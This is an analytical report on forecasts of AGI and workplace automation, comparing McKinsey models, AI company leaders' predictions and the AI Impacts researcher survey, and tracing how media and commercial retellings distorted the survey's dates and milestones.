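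Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, an article for Fortune, reported that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the same decade. If employers do this, the United States will pass the halfway mark ten years before the midpoint of the 2023 forecast for the world. That would not mean half of jobs disappear. Ramírez and colleagues equate 11 million workers with about 7% of employees, which implies a workforce of nearly 160 million. A drop in demand equivalent to 36 million jobs would then be about 23% of the workforce, less than half the share of hours automated, before counting any new jobs.

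Another hedge was dropped, this time making the forecast more reassuring. Ramírez and colleagues wrote that the country is "likely to have more jobs" in 2035. *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026) is a Fortune article by one of the report's authors. The summary above it says the research found that the country "will have more jobs", though Fortune's editors may have written that line.

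A McKinsey analysis from October 2026 also shows how much the estimated value of AI use can depend on AI's price, which enters the 2023 model at the fifth step. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports that the firm valued cost-effective AI use across selected tasks at $2.52 trillion a year, but at only $1.67 trillion if AI cost 30% more.

### Which capability dates came true

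The capability dates are easier to check than the automation dates, because some of them have passed. The years below are approximate medians for matching the median person at business tasks:

| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | No agreed test |
| Logical reasoning and problem-solving | 2043 | 2023 | Reached, probably a year or more late |
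| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 | Reached on standard tests by 2024 |
| Sensing emotions | 2037 | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Responding socially and emotionally | 2048 | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | Not yet due |
| Coordinating with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | Not yet due |

For language, the evidence is fairly good. MUFG's *AI Performance vs. Humans* (2025), a bank's chart of Stanford University data, shows AI passing the human level on a wide range of tests by 2024, including reading comprehension and English. These tests are not business tasks, and developers may train their models to do well on them. Even so, the 2017 forecast of 2055 now looks about three decades too late.

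Reasoning is harder to date. GPT-4, the best public model of mid-2023, scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the estimate of 2023 was probably too early. It was not far off, however. Hamel and Zanini, who are not AI enthusiasts, accept that models have since solved competition-level mathematics problems, and by 2026 OpenAI's models were producing and checking proofs in research mathematics. The 2017 estimate of 2043 was too late by a much wider margin.

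The 2023 panel doesn't deserve much credit yet. A 2023 date in a report from June 2023 is closer to an observation than a forecast, and the only real prediction in the table whose date has passed is the one about language. The dates for social and emotional skills will be a better test. Yee and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that work drawing heavily on these skills was still largely beyond AI, and gave the example of a salesperson who senses that a client is losing interest. According to McKinsey's 2023 forecast, AI should be about as good at that as the median person by 2030. Coordination may come sooner than 2035, since developers already have protocols that let teams of AI agents communicate. However, Yee and colleagues did not think that machines could yet coordinate reliably at scale.

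## Forecasts in company leaders' essays and interviews

The heads of AI companies usually give their forecasts in a sentence or two of an essay or interview and say little about how they arrived at them, whereas McKinsey published a model that readers could examine in detail. The leaders' forecasts have still spread widely, and the European Commission later relied on some of them for its own timeline claim.

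### Altman's "few thousand days"

Sam Altman published "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website on 23 September 2024. He wrote that "it is possible" that superintelligence would arrive "in a few thousand days (!)", and added that it might take longer but that he was confident of getting there. Superintelligence means AI vastly smarter than people, which is a higher bar than AGI. Counting in days makes the forecast sound sooner than it is. If "a few thousand" means two to five thousand, the period runs from March 2030 to June 2038.

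Business coverage mostly kept Altman's hedge, but in a more excited tone. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, quoted "it is possible", while Fortune's headline added "just". TechSpot told readers that superintelligence was "a lot closer than you might think" before quoting the hedge. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) focused instead on Altman's argument that "deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems", and pointed out that AI still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a great deal to run.

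### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", from October 2024, describes a much more precise milestone, which he called "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. It would have no body, but could control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies, which could work separately or together, each ten to a hundred times faster than a person. A system that matched ordinary professionals at every cognitive task would count as AGI, but could still fall well short of powerful AI.

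Amodei thought that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take far longer. He set the question of timing aside and assumed it would come reasonably soon. His best-known forecast is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Readers who conclude that he expects this progress by 2036 are adding ten years to the earliest arrival date he thought possible.

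The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported Amodei's full statement about timing, but put "AGI" in the headline where he had written "powerful AI". Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic CEO Makes Radical New AI Predictions* changed his claims more, telling marketers that he "confidently predicts" AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "at everything" and cures "all diseases". Amodei had written "most" in both places. Lockwood, who keeps a dated list of AI leaders' forecasts, lists Amodei as expecting superintelligence "as early as 2026", although he had given 2026 only as the earliest date.

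In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI and wrote that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out. He presented this as a restatement of the 2024 essay, but the earliest date had moved from 2026 to about 2027. An earliest possible date has to move later if it gets close and nothing has happened, so the change doesn't make the first forecast wrong. He was also more definite about the next few years, in which he saw "a very strong chance" of powerful AI.

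Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Amodei's essay, AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and said this might be his most explicit prediction yet. But Amodei had explicitly said he was assuming only "a decent chance" of this, "not that powerful AI is definitely coming in 1–2 years".

### Huang's tests

In March 2024, someone at a Stanford economic forum asked Jensen Huang how long it would take to create computers that think like people. Huang said the answer depended on the goal. According to a Reuters report in TechCentral, he was "guessing" that in five years AI would do well on every test the industry could think to list. He said AGI might be much further away by other definitions, because scientists disagree about how minds work and engineers need a defined target. Stanford's own account, SIEPR's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2024), adds that he wasn't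 sure whether AI could ever mimic the human mind.

He repeated the condition at Nvidia's conference later that month. Dataconomy (2024) reported that he believed AGI would arrive within five years if it meant software doing very well on a set of tests, "or maybe 8% better than most people". Basheer (2024) explained the condition in *‘AGI Will be a Reality by 2029’ Says Nvidia’s CEO*, but anyone who read only the headline saw an unconditional date for AGI in quotation marks. TechCentral's headline, "Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests within five years", was accurate.

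The difference between passing a law exam and doing a lawyer's job matters to an employer. An exam lasts a few hours and supplies all the facts, but a lawyer has to find them, remember what the client said months earlier, and notice when the other side has changed its mind.

### Suleyman's 12 to 18 months

Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, made the boldest of these claims in a Financial Times interview in February 2026. He expected AI to reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". For people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, he said AI would fully automate "most of those tasks" within 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

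Suleyman made two claims, one about AI's capability and one about its adoption. Even if AI could do most of an accountant's tasks by August 2027, he would be wrong if accountants were still doing them.

Headlines soon dropped the word "most" from the forecast. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) kept the word in its text and gave reasons for doubt, including a report that lawyers and accountants were using AI for narrow tasks with marginal gains. But Fortune's headline for the article referred to "all white-collar work". Three days later, Allwork.Space ran the same article as *Microsoft AI Chief Predicts All White-Collar Work Will Be Done By AI* (2026).

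In May the business press repeated Suleyman's prediction as if it were new. In a commentary from UTS (2026), an Australian university, the researcher Michael Davis pointed out that three months of the forecast period had already passed. Davis also noted that the tasks Suleyman had in mind were routine, such as writing documents, filling in spreadsheets and looking things up.

### From prediction error to economic value

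Altman and Amodei both rely on scaling laws, the part of their forecasts with the most research behind it. Developers train models of different sizes and measure each one's error in predicting text that was not in its training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper that Amodei co-wrote before he left to found Anthropic, found that this error falls as a power law of computing power, data and model size. For computing power, the law is roughly L = a / C^0.05, where L is the error, C is the computing power and a is a constant, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 11%.

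Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) goes a good deal further:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
3. The social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential".

He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

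The table below shows how these claims fit together. The starting error of 4 and all the values in dollars are invented.

| Computing power | Prediction error | "Intelligence" | Value, if super-exponential | Value, if it only doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | $1 | $1 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1 | $10 | $2 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 2 | $1,000 | $4 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 3 | $1,000,000 | $8 |

The research supports the column of prediction errors. An error of 4.00 is equivalent to choosing among about 55 equally likely next words, and an error of 2.83 to choosing among about 17.

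Altman can only get from that result to "intelligence" by treating every 11% cut in error as an equal step, which is a choice of scale. Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they do tasks such as auditing a company's accounts. Some evidence supports Altman, since scores on many benchmarks have also risen steadily with computing power. OpenAI found that its o1 model got steadily better at coding problems as it was given up to a hundred times longer to work on them.

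The case for investment depends on value, which scaling laws don't predict. Spending a thousand times more on computing power brings in a million times more in the super-exponential column but only eight times more in the last column, where a sensible investor would have stopped long before. Both columns are compatible with the same errors. Falling costs would help, but Altman's second observation is about making existing abilities cheaper, so it doesn't show when new ones will arrive.

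Altman gives no evidence for the third observation, though it could be true. An AI agent that does 90% of a job still needs a person to supervise it. Automating the last 10% would remove that need, so it may be worth more than automating the first 90%.

None of this produces a date for AGI, because a forecaster would need to know how fast computing power will grow and what level of error corresponds to AGI. The computing power behind leading models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes five years, but nobody knows what level of error corresponds to AGI.

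*Three Observations* gives no date for AGI, which it loosely defines as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Altman wrote only that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. His dated claims are about 2035. By then, he wrote, "perhaps" everyone would be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person could in 2025, and anyone "should be able to" draw on intellectual capacity equivalent to that of everyone alive in 2025. It is unclear whether "should" expresses a forecast or a wish. He was more modest about AI agents, which he expected to need a lot of supervision and to be surprisingly bad at some things.

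Amodei's argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* is better suited to a forecast, because it rests on progress over time. Three years earlier, he wrote, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and now it was starting to solve open mathematical problems. If the trend continues, which he says is not certain, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He adds that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next model. But the trend covers the skills that researchers can measure. Amodei has to assume that other skills will keep up and that someone will keep paying for the computing power.

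### A close reading of two essays

Barkett compared "The Intelligence Age" with "Machines of Loving Grace" using critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that asks how a text's wording and omissions serve the institution behind it. Altman's essay has about a thousand words and Amodei's about ten thousand, and their styles are very different. Barkett found four moves in both:

- Self-exemption: the author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous promises. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to forecast a doubling of the human lifespan.
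- Teleological naturalization: the author presents AGI as the next stage of history, when it is really the result of decisions by companies and investors. Altman gets from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences.
- Qualified acknowledgment: the author admits a problem and immediately explains why things will turn out well. Altman accepts that jobs will change, but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".
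- Implicit indispensability: the author leaves out competitors, revenue and investors, but describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like his.

The second move matters most for timelines. If readers see AGI as simply the next stage of history, they may ask only when it will come and forget that companies could slow down or governments could stop them.

The evidence for self-exemption is thin in Altman's case. Barkett relies on a short passage in which Altman concedes that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story", which admits a risk but doesn't distance him from hype. Barkett also risks counting everything as confirmation, because he reads Amodei's caution as only adding to his authority. Barkett answers that Amodei's opening caveats, unlike ordinary hedges, don't narrow the claims that follow them. Yet Amodei does narrow his claims, since he lists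 five things that limit what intelligence can achieve and doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year.

Barkett concludes that these companies' position pushes their leaders towards this style, but two essays can't establish that. Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity, and that no other company is in quite the same position for comparison. Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next.

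### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

All four leaders sell something that a short timeline makes more attractive. OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion when "The Intelligence Age" appeared, TechSpot noted at the time. Nvidia had more than 80% of the AI chip market, according to an estimate quoted by SIEPR. TechSpot reported in 2026 that Suleyman had told the Financial Times about "professional-grade AGI", which Microsoft expected to win a large share of the enterprise market.

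Company leaders also see new models months before anyone else does. Amodei wrote that his view depended partly on how the next few months of models were "shaping up". Altman said in November 2024 that the rate of progress was continuing, and by January 2025 he was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Between those two statements, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which solved about a quarter of a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved hardly any.

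One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether a leader's predicted dates change with technical results or with fundraising. This is hard to do for Altman, because he published "The Intelligence Age" while OpenAI was raising money and eleven days after it released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model.

Demis Hassabis's forecasts are a better test, because Google owns his company, so he doesn't have to raise money from outside investors. In autumn 2024 he thought AGI might come in "as soon as 10 years". In January 2025 he said it was "probably three to five years away", and in October 2026 he shortened his estimate again. This suggests technical progress explains a good part of the change. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Google also sells AI and Hassabis hears his rivals' forecasts.

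Both explanations could be true without anyone lying. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start a company to build it, so the heads of AI companies would probably have short timelines even if they owned no shares.

Researchers outside the companies have been more doubtful about scaling. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Most respondents were academics, who have their own stake in the view that AI needs new ideas more than bigger data centres.

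The survey contradicts the leaders less than it seems to, because its question was about a method, not a date, and the companies keep changing their methods. OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, are trained on problems with checkable answers as well as on predicting text. Someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030. But the result does count against reading *Three Observations* as showing that money alone will produce AGI.

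### The leaders' record by December 2026

Most of the dates haven't arrived yet, but two other forecasts had earlier deadlines. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. According to Lockwood's list, Altman told a journalist in 2026 that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI.

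| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2024: AI does well on every human test | March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Altman, 2024: superintelligence is possible in a few thousand days | 2030 to 2038 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, 2024: powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | No deadline | No released system meets the full definition |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Too early |
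| Suleyman, 2026: AI fully automates most office tasks done on a computer | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman, 2026: an internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | A few weeks left |

Under Amodei's definition, powerful AI must be able to prove unsolved theorems and be better than the best people at everything they do on a computer. By late 2026, AI had proved some of the most famous unsolved theorems, but no released system met the second requirement. So 2026 was probably too early, but much closer to right than most people would have guessed in 2024.

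Amodei's forecast about code also set too early a date. In January 2026, after the deadline had passed, he wrote that AI was writing "much of the code at Anthropic", and few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic does. Fortune judged that Amodei had been largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive but less accurate about their effects. If that is true of AI leaders generally, it is a reason to doubt Suleyman's forecast, which is mostly about effects.

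Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 will be hard for outsiders to check, because he would be judging an internal system by his own definition.

In March 2026 Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI," but he was using a different definition from the one in his 2024 forecast. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, explains that Fridman had set the test, which was whether AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". His 2024 forecast was about AI passing every human test, but many people who saw the headlines will have assumed that it had come true three years early.

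### The retreat from "AGI"

While Huang was announcing AGI, other leaders were dropping the term. Amodei dropped it in 2024. Business Insider reported that he preferred "powerful AI", and *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei* quotes his complaint that AGI is "an imprecise term" with a lot of "sci-fi baggage and hype". Kahn recalls that Altman told Bloomberg in early 2025 that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". Later that year, according to Lockwood, Altman called it "not a super-useful term". Suleyman's project at Microsoft aims for "superintelligence".

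The complaint about vagueness is fair, but Altman also had a legal reason to be careful. According to Kahn, Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI made Microsoft the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's models up to, but not including, AGI. A casual remark that AGI had arrived could therefore have raised questions about who had the right to sell it. In a footnote to *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that his use of the term "AGI" did not alter the definitions in that relationship. He said he included the note because some journalists would otherwise write "something silly".

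The terms that leaders use in place of "AGI" haven't made forecasts much easier to compare. Amodei defines his term carefully, but Altman does not do the same for "superintelligence," and Kahn notes that the public often confuses it with AGI. Journalists also tend to change the new terms back to "AGI," as The Decoder did with Amodei's.

Some researchers have tried to keep the term AGI useful by making it measurable. In March 2026 a group at Google DeepMind that included Shane Legg proposed testing AI on ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and comparing its results with a representative sample of adults. AI would have to match the median adult on all ten to count as AGI. The group offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing benchmarks measure worst.

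## One survey of AI researchers and its retellings

Writers who prefer to quote researchers over company leaders often cite 2047, a date from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in October 2023 and released the results in January 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives dates for human-level AI ranging from 2027 to 2116, depending on the question and on how likely the event had to be. Most retellings kept only one or two of these dates, and some attached them to different events.

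### What AI Impacts asked

The team emailed people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in 2022 and offered them $50 each. 15% replied. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, paid for the project.

A 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large, but it could distort the results if the other 85% think differently. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AGI would not be more likely to reply. This seems to have worked, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. That low share also means that few of the forecasts come from people who had studied the question closely. Researchers in industry were less likely to reply than academics, but most such characteristics had little connection with people's forecasts. The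 exception was that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. The survey told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

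A separate group answered a question about the full automation of labour, meaning the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts again asked about feasibility. The combined forecasts, with those from the previous year's survey, were:

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
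| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is strange. Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues admit that they don't know the reason for the gap. One possibility is that the people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have had adoption in mind, despite the instruction. Writers can accurately quote either year, depending on whether they want an early or a late date.

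### How the answers became one year

No respondent had to agree with 2047 for it to become the result. The team calculated it in three steps:

1. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. One might say 10% by 2033, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080.
2. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points, which gave that person's probability for every year.
3. It averaged everyone's curves, year by year. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

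An average like this can hide disagreement. If one researcher in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2027 and the other nine are certain that it won't, the average is 10%, although nobody gave that answer. The survey's respondents also disagreed widely, so the 10% for 2027 may come largely from a minority with very short timelines.

The format of the question made a big difference. AI Impacts gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for years, as in "in how many years will there be a 50% chance?" It gave the other half years and asked for probabilities, as in "how likely is it within 20 years?" Although these are two ways of asking for the same information, the first produced a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, and the second after 34 years, in 2057. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so the team weighted them equally, which produced the famous 2047 date.

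Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date also came 13 years closer, while the dates for the 32 tasks included in both came closer by an average of one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, and researchers who saw them seem to have changed their minds about AI in general far more than about specific tasks. This suggests that the HLMI date partly reflects the mood of the field.

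The survey still has some value, but the 2047 estimate is weak evidence by itself. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy guesses are sometimes fairly accurate, and they recommend using the results alongside other evidence.

### From "milestones" to "AGI milestones"

AI Impacts also asked about 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. The paper's abstract gives at least a 50% chance of "several milestones by 2028", including building a website that can take payments, writing a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new one, and downloading a language model and fine-tuning it (training it further for some purpose). The list also included folding laundry and winning at poker. A company could build AI that does many of these tasks without being close to AGI.

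In August 2025 the sentence reappeared, almost word for word, in MIT Technology Review Insights' *The road to artificial general intelligence*, a briefing for executives. The main difference was the added word "AGI". The briefing gives at least a 50% chance of "several AGI milestones by 2028", links to the AI Impacts paper, and doesn't mention websites or songs. The sentence before it is "Optimism is not confined to founders", and the paragraph before that covers Altman's and Amodei's forecasts. Readers would naturally conclude that researchers expected much the same as the founders did, and about as soon.

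The next sentence in the briefing correctly gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines will outperform people at every task. It leaves out the survey's forecast of a 50% chance by 2116 that all occupations could be fully automated.

MIT Technology Review Insights is the magazine's custom publishing division, and Arm, a processor designer, sponsored the briefing, as the cover and last page disclose. The division states that it "independently collected and reported on all findings", and the briefing does include people who disagree with the industry. François Chollet, who co-created a well-known reasoning test for AI, told the division that ideas were the bottleneck, not computing power. Even Arm's vice president, Ian Bratt, described AI as "still in the toddler phase".

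Arm probably cares more about how companies build AGI than about the date. The briefing recommends "heterogeneous computing", which means combining several types of processor, and Arm sells designs for more than one type. Executives have a reason to read that recommendation if the date is close enough to plan for. Still, nothing shows that Arm asked for the extra word, and it may have been a slip. The phrase "several AGI milestones" also appears in the caption to a chart on the same page from Metaculus, a forecasting website where people were predicting general AI, so a writer could easily have mixed up the two sources.

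Arm then advertised the briefing on its own website. The first key takeaway in Arm's *What Does the Future Hold for Artificial General Intelligence?* is that experts predict "early AGI traits by 2026" and a "50% chance of full AGI by 2047". The briefing's source for 2026 is only one chief executive, Amodei, who had called it the earliest possible date. The 2047 forecast was for HLMI, not "full AGI". HLMI includes physical work, so the same researchers would probably have given an earlier date for AGI in the cognitive sense.

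Arm's page also credits the briefing to "MIT Technology Review and Arm". This omits the commercial division and presents Arm, the sponsor, as a co-developer, which is hard to reconcile with the division's claim of independence.

By November 2026, Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, a long web page from the technology research firm AIMultiple, summarised the briefing without mentioning custom publishing or Arm, the sponsor. The summary's heading calls the briefing a report "by MIT". MIT owns the magazine, but a reader who sees "by MIT" will think of professors.

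| | Expected by 2028 | Expected by 2047 | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | "Several milestones", such as a payment site | Machines outperform people at every task | AI researchers |
| MIT Technology Review Insights | "Several AGI milestones" | The same | "One expert survey" |
| Arm's web page | "Early AGI traits", by 2026 | "Full AGI" | "Experts" |
| AIMultiple | "Generalized milestones, such as knowledge transfer and broad reasoning" | Machines surpass people at "all economically valuable tasks" | MIT |

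AIMultiple replaces the payment site and the pop song with knowledge transfer and broad reasoning, two of the hardest problems in AI. It also changes the condition attached to 2047. AI Impacts had asked respondents to assume that science would continue as usual, but Dilmegani makes the date depend on better algorithms, autonomous learning and "advances in compute efficiency", which was Arm's main theme.

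Dilmegani also lists the AI Impacts survey under its own name elsewhere on the page. A careful reader will see 2047 twice, once from AI researchers and once apparently from MIT, and may reasonably think the second confirms the first.

### AIMultiple's headline date

AIMultiple first published its page on AGI timing in 2017 and has updated it ever since. The firm advises companies on technology, and the page now includes an offer to automate one of the reader's business processes free of charge. Three versions show how its answer to "when?" changed:

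| Version | Predictions in the title | Headline date | Surveys listed on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,700 | "Before the end of the century" | Majority before 2060 |
| May 2025 | 8,590 | "Around 2040" for researchers, about 2030 for entrepreneurs | Mostly 50% between 2040 and 2061 |
| November 2026 | 10,000 | "Between late 2020s and early 2030s" | Mostly 50% between 2047 and 2061 |

The headline date moved decades earlier, while the survey dates hardly changed. The earliest survey date even moved seven years later between the second and third versions, because AIMultiple corrected a mistake. In May 2025, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* had given the result of the AI Impacts survey as 2040 instead of 2047. The wrong date may have come from the half of respondents whose answers gave 17 years, or it may simply be a slip.

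The current headline date comes from elsewhere on the page. The "10,000 predictions" in the title consist of about 6,000 survey responses, 3,900 forecasts from prediction markets and similar sites, and the views of 18 individuals. Most of the dates in the late 2020s and early 2030s come from the markets and the individuals, many of whom run AI companies. Most of the surveys, which supply about 60% of the predictions, point to the middle of the century.

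The expert surveys described on AIMultiple's page add up to about 5,100 people, not 6,000. The total passes 6,000 if it includes 601 members of the public from another survey and 475 respondents to an AAAI survey that didn't ask for a date, but AIMultiple doesn't explain how it counted. The 11 surveys are also less independent than the list suggests, because about 3,900 of the respondents took part in one of three rounds of essentially the same survey, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

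A more basic problem with AIMultiple's chart is that, for each year, it plots the weighted average of a category's forecasts, even if they concern different events. In 2022, for example, 172 Metaculus users expected AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's) in 2029, and 81 users gave 2035 as the year when top forecasters would expect AGI. Weighted by the number of people, the average is about 2031, which isn't a forecast of either event.

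AIMultiple's list of individual forecasts includes one of AGI in 2040 from Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory. A reader commented under the 2024 version of AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* that Winston had been joking. Winston had said that people had spent the past 50 years predicting that human-level AI was 20 years away, and that he would give the same answer only "with a knife at my throat". AIMultiple replied, "We should have read the source more carefully," and added a note that Winston found the date hard to estimate, but it still listed him at 2040 in November 2026.

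The 2024 version of AIMultiple's page also claimed that the majority of participants in every survey expected the singularity before 2060. In one of the surveys on that page, only 45% expected it by then, while 34% gave a later date and 21% answered never. The term "singularity" is also confusing, because AIMultiple uses it to mean AGI, but many people use it for the runaway progress that might follow AGI.

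AIMultiple deserves some credit for linking to its sources, keeping a log of changes, warning that entrepreneurs benefit from interest in AI, and listing past predictions that failed. It is also reasonable to give prediction markets more weight than surveys, since traders update their forecasts constantly and most of the surveys are years old. If that was the firm's reasoning, it could have put "prediction markets and entrepreneurs expect" in front of the date. Instead, in the summary at the top of the page, it presents the date as the result of analysing 10,000 predictions.

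### "As early as 2026" and the shrinking countdown

In early 2025 the science news site Live Science reported on AIMultiple's analysis of 8,590 predictions. *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* took its date from one of them, Amodei's. The rest of the headline adds that "not all scientists agree", and the article gives the range of 2040 to 2061.

The Live Science article also describes the AI Impacts survey as suggesting that researchers expect AGI "by 2040 at the latest". The researchers had given a 50% chance by 2047. AIMultiple wrote that HLMI was "estimated to occur until 2040", which gets the year wrong and leaves the probability unclear. Live Science apparently read "until" as a deadline, and so presented an even chance as a certainty.

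Live Science called the predictions "thousands of expert opinions" from scientists, AI experts and entrepreneurs. According to AIMultiple's own count, 3,290 of them, or 38%, came from Metaculus, where anyone can make a forecast.

Popular Mechanics covered the same analysis and kept shortening the timeline in its headline. The first version said humanity might achieve the singularity within 12 months, and the agency ThoughtLab soon told its blog readers that "some are now saying it could happen within the next 12 months". In September, the blogger intuitivefred888 (2025) reposted the article under its second headline, *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest*. By January 2026, Popular Mechanics had changed the headline to *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest*.

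All three headlines count down to the first half of 2026. The magazine produced the countdown by treating Amodei's earliest possible date as the expected one and subtracting the time that had passed. No scientific discovery had brought the singularity closer. The text of the September version did place Amodei at one end of "the prediction spectrum", but it also said he would give it "about 6 more months or so", which he hadn't said. A summary above the January version says that most of the predictions put AGI before the end of the 21st century. A reader of the headline alone could have come away with a date up to 74 years earlier than a reader of the summary alone.

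No singularity occurred in the first half of 2026. People who remember the headline may now think scientists were wrong, although hardly any of those in the analysis had predicted it.

### Old answers, new publication date

In October 2025, 21 months after the preprint, the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the final version of the AI Impacts survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, opens there with the words "In October 2023". Peer review is a reason to trust the paper's analysis more, but the survey answers were two years old when it was published.

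PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* told business readers that researchers had released the survey "this month" but did not say when the respondents answered it. They answered in October 2023, when GPT-4 was the best public model. Anyone who took the forecasts as current would have thought that researchers still expected HLMI in 2047 after two more years of progress, including the first reasoning models, although nobody had asked them again.

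In other ways this is one of the better retellings. PYMNTS gave the 10% and 50% dates correctly, kept the definition of HLMI, wrote that such systems would be "feasible" by 2047, and was the only outlet discussed here to report 2116. However, it explained the later date as a "long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". That explanation would make sense for a question about when employers would actually automate every job, but AI Impacts had asked when they could do so.

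### Which changes are hardest to catch

The retellings changed the survey in at least five ways, and a reader would need to look in a different place to notice each one:

| Change | Case | Where the reader could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed milestone | A payment website became an "AGI milestone" | The list of tasks in the survey |
| Outlier as headline | Amodei's earliest date became what "scientists suggest" | The article under the headline |
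| Median as deadline | An even chance became "at the latest" | The survey's abstract |
| Lost sponsor | Arm's briefing became a report "by MIT" | The briefing's cover or last page |
| Old data as new | Answers from 2023 became news in 2025 | The first line of the journal paper |

The renamed milestone is probably the most damaging error. Both numbers in the sentence, 50% and 2028, are correct, so an editor who checked them against the abstract could easily miss the problem. A misleading headline is cruder and annoys people more, but anyone who reads the article can correct it.

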